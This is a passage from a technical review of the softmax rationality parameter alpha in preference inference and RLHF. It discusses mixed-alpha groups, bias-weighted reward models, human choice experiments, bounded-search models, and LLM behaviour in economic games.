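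The fitted alpha also depends on how the model treats later choices. When modelling a demonstration, Ghosal and colleagues add an entropy bonus for later choices, while Bajgar and colleagues assume, like the confident planner, that the best action will follow. Suppose a soft Bellman planner with alpha = 2 chooses between stopping for 0.5 and continuing to a choice between 1 and 0. An observer who assumes a confident planner and looks only at this first step will estimate alpha at 2.25. An alpha fitted with one kind of model therefore needs recalibrating before it is used in the other.

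### Groups with mixed alphas

Data often come from many people, and a group of softmax agents with different alphas does not behave like one softmax agent. Suppose everyone in a group has the same utilities, but half have alpha = 1 and half have alpha = 10. The table shows how often they choose the better of two options.

| Utility gap | People with alpha = 1 | People with alpha = 10 | Whole group | Alpha that fits the group |
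|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 73% | 63% | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 99% | 81% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 73% | almost 100% | 87% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 88% | almost 100% | 94% | 1.4 |

For very small gaps, the fitted alpha is close to the average of 5.5. As the gap grows, the fitted alpha falls towards 1, because the careless half makes nearly all the remaining errors.

An observer who fits a single alpha therefore misjudges the relative sizes of the gaps. From the group's choices, a gap of 1 looks only 3.6 times as large as a gap of 0.1, when it is ten times as large. Changing the assumed alpha doesn't help, since it rescales both gaps by the same factor.

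The group also violates IIA, though each member satisfies it. If half the commuters have alpha = 1 and half have alpha = 20, the group takes the train 3.8 times as often as the motorway. When the back road closes, the ratio falls to 3.3, because the commuters who had been using it are mostly those with alpha = 1, and they choose almost evenly between the other two routes.

To avoid these errors, an observer can estimate a separate alpha for each person or estimate how alpha varies across the group. Either approach works best with several choices from each person. If each person makes only one choice between the same two options, an observer cannot tell whether alpha varies across the group.

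### What a wrong alpha does

An observer who assumes alpha = 10 for the person in the first example infers a utility gap of log(4)/10, or 0.14, instead of 0.3. The observer still ranks the options correctly, but the error matters when the gap has to be weighed against something else. For example, an assistant that could get the person the better option by giving up 0.2 units of utility elsewhere would wrongly decline, because 0.2 exceeds 0.14. If it assumed alpha = 1, it would infer a gap of 1.39 and be willing to give up more than four times the utility that the better option adds.

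With few observations, a wrong alpha also makes the observer too confident or not confident enough. Suppose the observer knows that two options differ in utility by 0.3, thinks each is equally likely to be the better one, and then sees the person choose the worse one. The observer then gives the truth a probability of 43 per cent if they assume alpha = 1, 20 per cent if they assume alpha = 4.6, and only 0.25 per cent if they assume alpha = 20. At alpha = 20, a single mistake makes the observer almost certain of the wrong answer. At infinite alpha, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan explain, each choice becomes a strict constraint on the utilities, so a single mistake permanently rules out the truth.

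#### The case for underestimating

Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect of alpha in simulated grid worlds, where a robot had to infer how much a person valued squares of different colours. The simulated person demonstrated a route, compared two routes or stopped the robot partway along one. The robot received five responses of one kind and chose among 1,000 possible sets of values. The researchers compared robots that used a fitted alpha, a default of 1 or the true alpha. When the person's choices were very noisy, the fitted alpha did much better than the default and about as well as the true value. Overestimating alpha did more harm than underestimating it.

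A simple bound explains the difference. Under the true utilities, the probability of a choice whose expected utility is d below the best is at most exp(−alpha × d). An observer who assumes a high alpha therefore treats a mistake as strong evidence against the true utilities, while one who assumes a low alpha keeps more hypotheses about the utilities open.

They also claim that a low alpha does no harm when the person never makes mistakes, because the true utilities remain a maximum-likelihood estimate at any alpha. I don't think this is correct, because their proof leaves out the normalising sum Z. If someone always takes an option that is better by 0.3, a larger gap would make those choices more probable at any finite alpha above zero, so the maximum-likelihood gap is as large as the observer's assumptions allow. The observer ranks the options correctly but may greatly exaggerate the difference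 between them.

Bajgar and colleagues tested the effect of assuming a wrong alpha in a newer method for inferring rewards from behaviour. They used four values of alpha to produce grid-world experts ranging from nearly random to nearly perfect, and had the learner assume each value for each expert. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, and measured how much less probability the learner gave to the best action than the expert did. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed that the expert was less rational than it was. The effect depended on the amount of data, but overall a slight underestimate appeared safer than an overestimate.

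This test covers small grid worlds and experts that actually follow the softmax rule. It also measures the probability of the best action, so it doesn't show how much a wrong alpha reduces reward. In the paper's other experiments, the learner received the true alpha. The paper leaves inferring alpha from the demonstrations to future work.

#### When the advice fails

Both studies support modestly underestimating alpha when data are scarce and the observer mainly needs to avoid being misled by mistakes. For other purposes, underestimating alpha can be worse than overestimating it.

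Underestimating alpha is no safer than overestimating it when, for example, an observer compares inferred utilities with costs. Halving alpha doubles the inferred utility gap, and doubling alpha halves it. A low alpha therefore exaggerates how much people care, and the assistant that assumed alpha = 1 would spend far too much on small improvements.

Assuming too low an alpha also wastes evidence from skilled people. In the example with two equally likely possibilities, each choice changes the observer's log-odds by alpha × 0.3. An observer who assumes a tenth of the true alpha therefore needs ten times the margin of good choices over bad ones to become as confident as an observer who assumes the true value. This may be a serious loss if each demonstration takes an expert's time.

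The assumed alpha can also affect what kind of feedback an observer asks for. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons taught the robot more than demonstrations when alpha was low, and that demonstrations taught it more when alpha was high, even when the person's alpha was the same for both. A robot that underestimates a skilled person's alpha may therefore keep asking for comparisons when it should ask for a demonstration.

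### Different alphas for different judgements

People may choose more carefully in some tasks than in others. Comparing two routes for a robot may be much easier than steering it along a good one, so the model might need a higher alpha for comparisons than for demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues recommend fitting a separate alpha for each kind of feedback instead of using a default. Other researchers have varied alpha with the judge's expertise, or with signs that a question is difficult, such as the time spent on it.

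Alpha can also appear to change over time when it doesn't. Suppose the person in the first example didn't know at first which option was better, so they chose evenly for the first half of the observations and then chose the better one 80 per cent of the time. Over all the observations, 65 per cent of the choices are correct, which implies an alpha of 2.1 instead of 4.6, even though the early errors came from ignorance about the options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues handle this by keeping alpha fixed and letting the learner's value estimates improve, and they stress that the softmax rule is not a model of learning.

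#### Lowering alpha where bias is likely

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and give each judgement its own alpha. They train reward models on human comparisons and want judgements that reflect a cognitive bias to count for less. One such bias is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of reds in roulette makes black more likely on the next spin.

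A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen reply reflects a bias. The judgement's alpha is then

alpha = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k determines how sharply alpha falls around it. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a judgement with D = 0.1 gets an alpha of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. The estimate concerns the reply that the person chose, and not just the question, so a good answer to a misleading question keeps a high alpha.

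Letting alpha vary between judgements can reverse which answer gets the higher estimated reward. Suppose three out of four people prefer a biased answer to a correct one. With any fixed positive alpha, the best-fitting rewards rank the biased answer higher. The gap is 1.10 at alpha = 1, and a lower alpha makes it larger. If instead the three biased judgements have an alpha of 0.02 and the correct one has 0.98, the best-fitting gap is 3.5 in favour of the correct answer.

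Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 multiple-choice questions designed to elicit 29 biases. They turned each question into a choice between the correct answer and a biased one, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model, then tested the language model on 2,900 new questions with ten attempts at each.

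| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 42.4% |
| Biased labels, fixed alpha | about 1.7% |
| Biased labels, alpha varied by judgement | 67.6% |

Fixed alphas of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 gave similarly poor results, as expected if a fixed alpha mainly rescales the rewards. Random alphas did no better. When five labels in six were biased, the varied alpha still gave 53.5 per cent correct answers. A second language model improved from 45.8 to 60.0 per cent with the same method. On a smaller set of questions, with only 21 for testing, the gain of 8.3 percentage points over the untrained model was not statistically significant. Performance on a general test of truthfulness hardly changed.

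The method depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed alpha. For the four it identified with less than 55 per cent accuracy, the share rose by one point at most. The researchers also added random errors to the judge's estimates, reducing its accuracy from 83 to 57 per cent, and calculated that the changes to alpha still did more good than harm on average. But this calculation covers only the alphas, and they do not report training new models with the noisier judge.

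The biased labels were artificial, and every question had a known correct answer. The researchers also used some of the correct answers to tune the threshold, and used labelled examples to correct the judge. The main comparisons are with fixed and random alphas, so they don't establish whether lowering alpha works better than discarding the flagged judgements. Real preferences often have no correct answer, so a judge might mistake an unusual taste for a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say they prefer. They defend the method by arguing that it applies only where long-standing psychological research has found that people choose less rationally.

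Letting alpha depend on the choice itself also has a theoretical drawback. In the earlier example, with a reward gap of 3.5, the formula gives the correct answer a probability of 0.97 if the person chooses it (alpha = 0.98), and the biased answer a probability of 0.48 if the person chooses that (alpha = 0.02). These add up to 1.45, so they can't both be probabilities of what one person will do. The varied alpha is better understood as a weight on each piece of evidence than as a measure of how rationally the person chose.

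An alpha near zero can give a biased judgement almost no influence on the reward model, but it can't represent the direction of the bias. The observer also can't learn a separate alpha for every judgement from the judgements alone, because each judgement adds another unknown. Learning which judgements to trust requires another source of information, such as a calibration task, a record of the person's other choices, or a judge with access to the answer.

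## How well the rule describes real choices

The softmax rule implies that people make an error less often when it would lose them more utility. The derivations based on limited computation add that alpha rises with the computation a person can use for the choice. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a commuter whose tastes change from morning to morning takes slightly worse routes more often than terrible ones, and thinking longer does not change this. Another commuter might take the best route when she has time to think and a random one when rushed. She makes fewer errors when she has more time, but her errors are as often terrible as slight.

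### Whether costlier errors are rarer

Players in the game experiments mostly avoided costlier errors more, though no single alpha fitted all the games. Psychologists have a simpler test, in which a person chooses again and again between two levers. Suppose the first lever is correct on 70 per cent of trials and the second on the other 30 per cent. Always choosing the first is best, yet many people choose it only about 70 per cent of the time, a pattern known as probability matching. If the better lever is correct with probability p, matching loses

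(1 − p) × (2p − 1) × (reward for a correct choice − reward for a wrong one)

on each trial, compared with always choosing that lever. With p = 0.7, the loss is 1.2 cents if a correct choice earns 10 cents and a wrong one nothing. It is 6 cents if a correct choice earns 50.

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, calculated this loss for 25 experiments from an earlier review. They compared it with how closely people in each experiment approached the best strategy, measured as the number of imagined outcomes a person seemed to consult per choice. The two measures, both on logarithmic scales, had a correlation of 0.61 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). People made fewer errors in experiments where errors lost them more. However, the experiments came from different laboratories, and because both measures are calculated from p, some of the correlation may come from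 the arithmetic.

Vul and colleagues take the result as evidence that people think harder when more is at stake. A fixed alpha would produce the same pattern. With p = 0.7, the levers differ in expected reward by 4 cents in the low-stakes version and 20 cents in the high-stakes version. At alpha = 0.3, with utility measured in cents, the softmax rule picks the better lever 77 per cent of the time in the low-stakes version and 99.8 per cent of the time in the high-stakes version.

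Under the KL cost, the person does more thinking at the higher stakes, because the divergence from an even choice rises from 0.15 to 0.68 while alpha stays the same. Alpha sets how much utility a person must gain to justify each extra unit of information, so higher stakes justify using more. To find out whether alpha depends on the computation available, an experimenter has to hold the stakes fixed and vary the time allowed.

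### Puzzles under time limits

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, did this with 30 people recruited online. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles arranged in a ring. The subject had to colour three circles in the centre so that every patch matched at least one of them in both colour and position. Only one of the eight possible colourings worked. Each puzzle was equivalent to a logic problem with six conditions on three yes-or-no variables.

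The subjects first practised on four puzzles, with 90 trials of ten seconds each. They then did 285 test trials lasting 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, in which a fifth, unpractised puzzle occasionally appeared. They didn't know how long a trial would last until a cue one second before the end.

For each subject, Ortega and Stocker tabulated how often the subject gave each answer to each puzzle at each duration. They fitted the full softmax rule to these frequencies, using the subject's overall frequency of each answer as the prior over actions. They let the utility of each answer vary only with the puzzle, and alpha only with the duration. They then chose the utilities and alphas that minimized the average KL divergence between the observed and predicted frequencies.

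If the utilities are free, the rule can fit any frequencies at a single duration, so testing it requires comparing durations. Five puzzles, eight answers and three durations give 105 independent frequencies. Once the prior is set, the model has 35 free utilities and two free ratios between the alphas. Under the model, more time must therefore strengthen every preference in a puzzle by the same factor.

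The fit was close, with an average error of 0.035 bits. Alpha rose by roughly the same amount each time the trial length doubled, so an extra second mattered less in longer trials. Ortega and Stocker also measured how much information each answer gave about the puzzle on the screen. As alpha grows, the fitted curve approaches 1.79 bits, the amount needed to tell the four practised puzzles apart, given how often each came up.

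Without the prior, the average error was 0.050 bits, more than 40 per cent higher. With a uniform prior, the model predicts that people under time pressure will choose more evenly, but these subjects fell back on familiar answers, such as the most common solution and the all-black or all-white colouring. The prior also allows a preference to reverse as alpha rises, as it did for the commuter whose habits favoured the back road. With a uniform prior and fixed utilities, the more common of two answers stays the same at every positive alpha.

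This is good evidence that alpha rises with time when the stakes are fixed. It doesn't show that errors that lose more utility are rarer, because Ortega and Stocker inferred the utilities from the same choices. All wrong answers to a puzzle failed equally, and one ranked above another only because the subject gave it more often. They also measured the model's error on the data they had fitted it to, and made subjects repeat any block with more than six failures, which kept the worst performances out of the data.

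The subjects may not have been solving the puzzles at all. The fifth puzzle was the most common practised one with its colours inverted, and they did not learn its solution. Ortega and Stocker suggest that practice taught people to recognise features of the four familiar puzzles. If so, alpha tracked the time needed to recognise a picture and recall its answer, which is a much simpler process than a search through possible actions. (The evidence from the fifth puzzle is thin. Each subject saw it 15 times, or about five times per duration, and the analysis added one to the count of each of the eight answers, so the added counts outnumbered the real ones.)

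The hidden deadlines also matter, because someone who knows that only a second remains can switch to a different method, such as checking one promising answer. This could change the relative strength of preferences as well as their overall strength. Ortega and Stocker acknowledge that their model leaves out this kind of planning.

### Deciding from a few samples

Nobody interrupted the subjects' thinking in the lever experiments, so they must have stopped for some other reason. Vul and colleagues argue that stopping early is often the best policy. In their model, a person imagines possible states of the world, each with the probability she assigns to it, and takes the action that is right in most of them. If she imagines only one state before each choice, her choices show probability matching.

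More samples help surprisingly little. The table assumes that the better of two actions is right with probability p, which is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1. It also assumes that imagining one state takes a tenth as long as carrying out an action, which Vul and colleagues consider a reasonable guess for most experiments. The last column shows how many correct choices a person makes in the time 100 actions would take without any thought.

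| Samples per choice | Correct choices | Correct choices in a fixed time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 1 | 67% | 61 |
| 3 | 70% | 54 |
| 5 | 71% | 48 |

Even unlimited sampling would raise accuracy only to 75 per cent, because the world is uncertain. One sample captures two thirds of the possible gain, and a person who earns something for each correct choice and loses nothing for a wrong one should stop there. If a wrong choice costs as much as a correct one earns, three samples become slightly better than one when an action takes more than nine times as long as a sample. With no penalty, a person should not even draw the first sample unless an action takes more than three times as long. (Vul and colleagues put this last threshold at two, but at that ratio guessing yields 50 correct choices and one sample yields 44.)

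More flexible stopping rules hardly change the advice. The best number of samples grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of options, as do response times in experiments (the Hick–Hyman law). The softmax rule doesn't predict response times unless someone adds a procedure.

One version of the sampling model does follow the softmax rule exactly. Let the person keep imagining states until one action leads the other by T. The odds of choosing the better action are then

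(p / (1 − p))^T

This is the softmax rule with alpha = T, a uniform prior, and the logarithm of an action's probability of being right in place of its expected utility. With p = 0.7, a person who waits for a lead of 1, 2 or 3 chooses the better action 70, 84 or 93 per cent of the time, after an average of 1, 3.4 or 6.4 samples. Alpha directly measures how much the person thinks here, but the person considers only which action is more likely to be right, not how much is at stake.

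The difference becomes serious when an unlikely outcome is very bad. Vul and colleagues use Russian roulette as their example. A milder example is a short cut worth 1 on five mornings in six and −100 on the other, when the alternative is worth 0. The short cut's expected utility is −15.8, so a softmax commuter with alpha = 1 takes it about once in seven million mornings. A commuter who imagines one morning and picks the better route for it takes the short cut 83 per cent of the time. If she imagines three mornings and compares the routes' averages, she takes it 58 per cent of the time, and if she imagines five, she takes it 40 per cent of the time.

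Making the bad morning ten times worse does not change these percentages, because she takes the short cut only when no bad morning comes to mind. Vul and colleagues suggest that people might protect themselves by imagining extreme outcomes more often than they occur. This would explain why people overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

### The same mistake twice

The softmax rule treats each choice as an independent random draw, so someone who picks the worse of two options 20 per cent of the time has about a one in ten million chance of picking it ten times in a row. If instead one person in five has the wrong idea about the options, the overall error rate is also 20 per cent, but those people make the same mistake every time. An observer cannot distinguish these cases from the average error rate alone, although they lead to different predictions about what a given person will do next.

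Real people seem to be closer to the second case in some tasks. Vul and colleagues describe an experiment in which more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven test items. The group's average answers closely matched those of an ideal reasoner who weighs every possible sorting rule by its probability. But such a reasoner did not reproduce individual people's patterns of answers, even with random noise added to each answer. Each person apparently adopted one or a few rules and applied them to all seven items.

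Similarly, when Vul and colleagues asked people several times for the price of an item such as a diamond ring, each person's guesses varied much less than the guesses of different people. The cause could be a lasting false belief or an example that the person remembers and reuses. Other experiments suggest reuse, because guesses by the same person become less alike after a delay and are less alike in people with poorer working memory.

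#### False beliefs and temptation

Consistent mistakes can mislead an observer trying to learn what someone values. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman studied this problem in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), using simulated agents that held false beliefs or gave in to temptation.

A person prefers a noodle bar to a café by 0.4 units of utility, but she believes the noodle bar has closed, so she eats at the café ten times. An observer assumes that she follows the softmax rule with alpha = 5, and at first considers it equally likely that she prefers either place by 0.4. Each visit then multiplies the observer's odds that she prefers the café by 7.4, and after ten visits the odds are nearly 500 million to one in favour of the wrong answer. If the observer allows a 10 per cent chance that she believes the noodle bar is closed, the same visits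 leave odds of only 3.5 to one. Softmax assigns a low error rate to each choice, but the first observer becomes nearly certain only because the rule treats the ten visits as independent.

Temptation misleads an observer in another way. Evans and his co-authors modelled it with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward's utility by 1 + k × delay, where k is a constant. Suppose k is 1, and a person can have a doughnut with utility 6 as soon as she reaches the shop, or a healthy meal with utility 10 one unit of time later. When she is three units away from the shop, she values the doughnut at 6/4, or 1.5, and the meal at 10/5, or 2, so she sets out for the meal. At the shop door she values the doughnut at 6 and the meal at 5, so she buys the doughnut.

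In one of their examples, an agent tempted like this heads for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, even though another branch of the shop was closer to where it started. A fixed liking for doughnuts can't explain that route. An observer who assumes softmax choice can only attribute it to noise or to a preference for that particular branch. An agent that foresees the temptation takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop, and the observer mistakes this sensible, planned detour for another random error.

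The researchers built planners with these biases and worked backwards from observed behaviour to the preferences, beliefs and biases that would best explain it. They then showed human subjects the same behaviour and asked them to infer the preferences. The subjects, like the model, attributed odd choices to systematic failings such as ignorance or temptation. This is evidence about how people interpret others, not about how often the failings occur.

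#### A distribution over policies

An observer can also allow for consistent mistakes without naming their cause. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) applies softmax to policies, each of which specifies how a person acts in every situation. Better policies are more probable, but a person keeps one policy throughout, so her mistakes at different moments are correlated. The observer starts with this distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule while watching her act.

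For example, suppose people's error rates average 20 per cent, but most people are either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, as in a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.8. After seeing someone make one error, an observer who knows this expects that person to repeat it 60 per cent of the time, and after three in a row, 80 per cent. An observer who uses the ordinary softmax rule, with a known alpha and known utilities, keeps predicting 20 per cent.

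Laidlaw and Dragan report that their model predicted people's behaviour, and helped a program cooperate with them, as well as models trained to imitate human data did, while using far less data. But their model gives policies with low expected utility a low initial probability, so it will fail to predict a serious mistake, even one that nearly everyone makes, until it has observed each new person making it. Evans et al.'s approach could predict such a mistake in advance if someone had already identified the bias behind it.

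### Limits on search

Some researchers treat alpha as a measure of ability. Xu and Ji (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, estimate an alpha for each student from the actions the student takes in a task, such as a puzzle or an educational game. In logs from a science game, students with a higher alpha earned more reward, completed more tasks and played more efficiently. This supports the measure only weakly, because alpha is by definition the tendency to choose actions of higher value, and the rewards help to determine those values. Xu and Ji also point out that in the earlier model they build on, a student may get a low alpha because they misunderstand the task or have a different goal.

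A search-budget model represents limited ability more directly, by giving the person a planning algorithm and a limit on how long it runs. For example, a person might choose between 0.4 now and a reward of 1 several steps down a path with no further choices. She looks ahead one step at a time, with a 10 per cent chance of stopping before each step. If she stops before seeing the reward, she takes the 0.4. The table compares her with a softmax planner whose alpha is 1.65, the value that makes both equally likely to choose the delayed reward when it is 1 and three steps away.

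| Distant reward | Steps away | Search budget: takes the path | Softmax: takes the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 73% |
| 1 | 3 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 10 | 35% | 73% |
| 2 | 3 | 73% | 93% |

Doubling the reward makes the softmax planner's error much rarer but leaves the limited searcher's error rate at 27 per cent, because she cannot respond to a reward she has not seen. Moving the reward further away does not affect the softmax planner, which knows every expected utility, but the limited searcher errs more often as the distance grows. At ten steps she makes the worse choice most of the time, whereas a softmax agent with a positive alpha and a uniform prior is always more likely to choose the better of two actions.

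Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, gave their simulated agents random budgets of this kind. An agent searches until its budget runs out, follows the partial plan it has found, and then searches again, so it may walk into a dead end and have to turn back. In their experiments, an observer using this model inferred goals more accurately than methods based on noisily optimal action, including from failed attempts. Under softmax with a moderate alpha, a long walk in the wrong direction is a series of independent errors, so an observer soon judges the true goal unlikely. In the budget model, the same walk is one planning mistake followed by several steps that carry out the plan correctly.

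Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas proposed a related method in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023). They infer a person's goals together with the number of steps the person's algorithm runs. They tested the method on routes through a maze, what speakers meant, and the next move in human chess games. It predicted behaviour at least as well as softmax models. The inferred budgets also correlated with measures of skill and task difficulty, as they should if they represent computation.

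Budget models describe choices as well as or better than the softmax rule, which is a modest advantage, but they require the observer to guess which algorithm the person runs. Someone who plans a chess move by recalling similar positions has no search depth in the relevant sense, so the fitted budget would be as much of a catch-all as alpha.

### Language models in three games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, combined softmax with several of its rivals in one model. They tested it on Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each language model played one to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule it knew, and chose a whole number from 0 to 10 in each round.

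In a public goods game, a contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together. In a collective-risk game, the players may lose part of what they keep if their joint contributions fall short of a threshold. In a resource game, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse. Choices also had stated environmental effects, which never affected anyone's earnings. Before each game, the language model received a prompt that either included one of 24 descriptions of what to care about or gave no such instruction.

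The preference part of the model has weights for money, for the gap between the players' earnings and for the environment, and a parameter that divides the concern for money between the player and its partner. Five more parameters describe how the player turns its preferences into choices:

- alpha, which governs a softmax choice among the actions
- a discount on later rounds
- the probability of looking only one round ahead
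- a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action
- the probability of a lapse, in which all 11 actions are equally likely.

The lapses work like the fixed-rate commuter's mistakes, so they weaken the link between the cost of an error and its frequency.

Abels and colleagues fitted the model to some scenarios and predicted choices in others. They compared it with four restricted versions.

| Preferences | How the player chooses | Result against the full model |
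|---|---|---|
| As instructed | Optimal planning, almost no noise | Generally worse |
| As instructed | All five parameters fitted | Worse, by a smaller margin |
| As instructed | Optimal planning, only alpha fitted | Worse |
| Fitted | Optimal planning, almost no noise | Worse on most or all measures |

In the third comparison, the full model predicted the actual choice more often than the version with only alpha fitted. Changing alpha alone never changes which action the softmax rule makes most likely, so that gain must come from the fitted preferences or the other four mechanisms. Changing alpha can still improve the predicted probabilities of the remaining actions.

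The fourth comparison is less informative than it looks, because the version with almost no noise sets alpha to 10,000, with utility measured in units of ten tokens. For a purely selfish player, a choice one token worse than the best is then less likely than the best by a factor of exp(1,000). Almost any source of randomness would improve on that version, whether or not errors follow the softmax rule. Abels and colleagues did not report removing the mechanisms one at a time. They also did not test a version with fitted preferences and alpha as the only departure from optimal planning, which would show how much a single alpha leaves unexplained.

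In the full model, alpha accounts for whatever the other mechanisms don't explain, as long as better actions are still more likely. Abels and colleagues say that a language model need not be calculating the values correctly and then choosing at random. Alpha could equally reflect mistakes in the calculation, or some concern that their utility function leaves out. It is also separate from the sampling temperature of 0.6 that they used to generate the replies.

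The fitted parameters carried over to other games to some extent. Abels and colleagues took all of them, including alpha, from one game and predicted choices in another without refitting. In most cases, these predictions matched the actual choice at least as often as those of an optimal planner given the instructions. The fitted model also assigned a higher probability to the observed choices in every case, but the researchers attribute the size of that advantage mainly to the fact that the optimal planner had almost no noise.

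Preferences measured outside the games predicted choices in them less well. Abels and colleagues gave the language models 15 standard or newly designed tests of concern for others and for the environment. Without instructions about what to value, all three models weighed their own and another's payoff about equally in the tests, but gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff in the games. The mismatch persisted in final rounds, when there were no later rounds to plan for. In the public goods game, Muse and Qwen kept much more for themselves than their test answers implied. If they had valued both players' money equally, a lower alpha would have made their contributions more varied, but no positive alpha would have made keeping the tokens their most likely choice when contributing raised the joint total.
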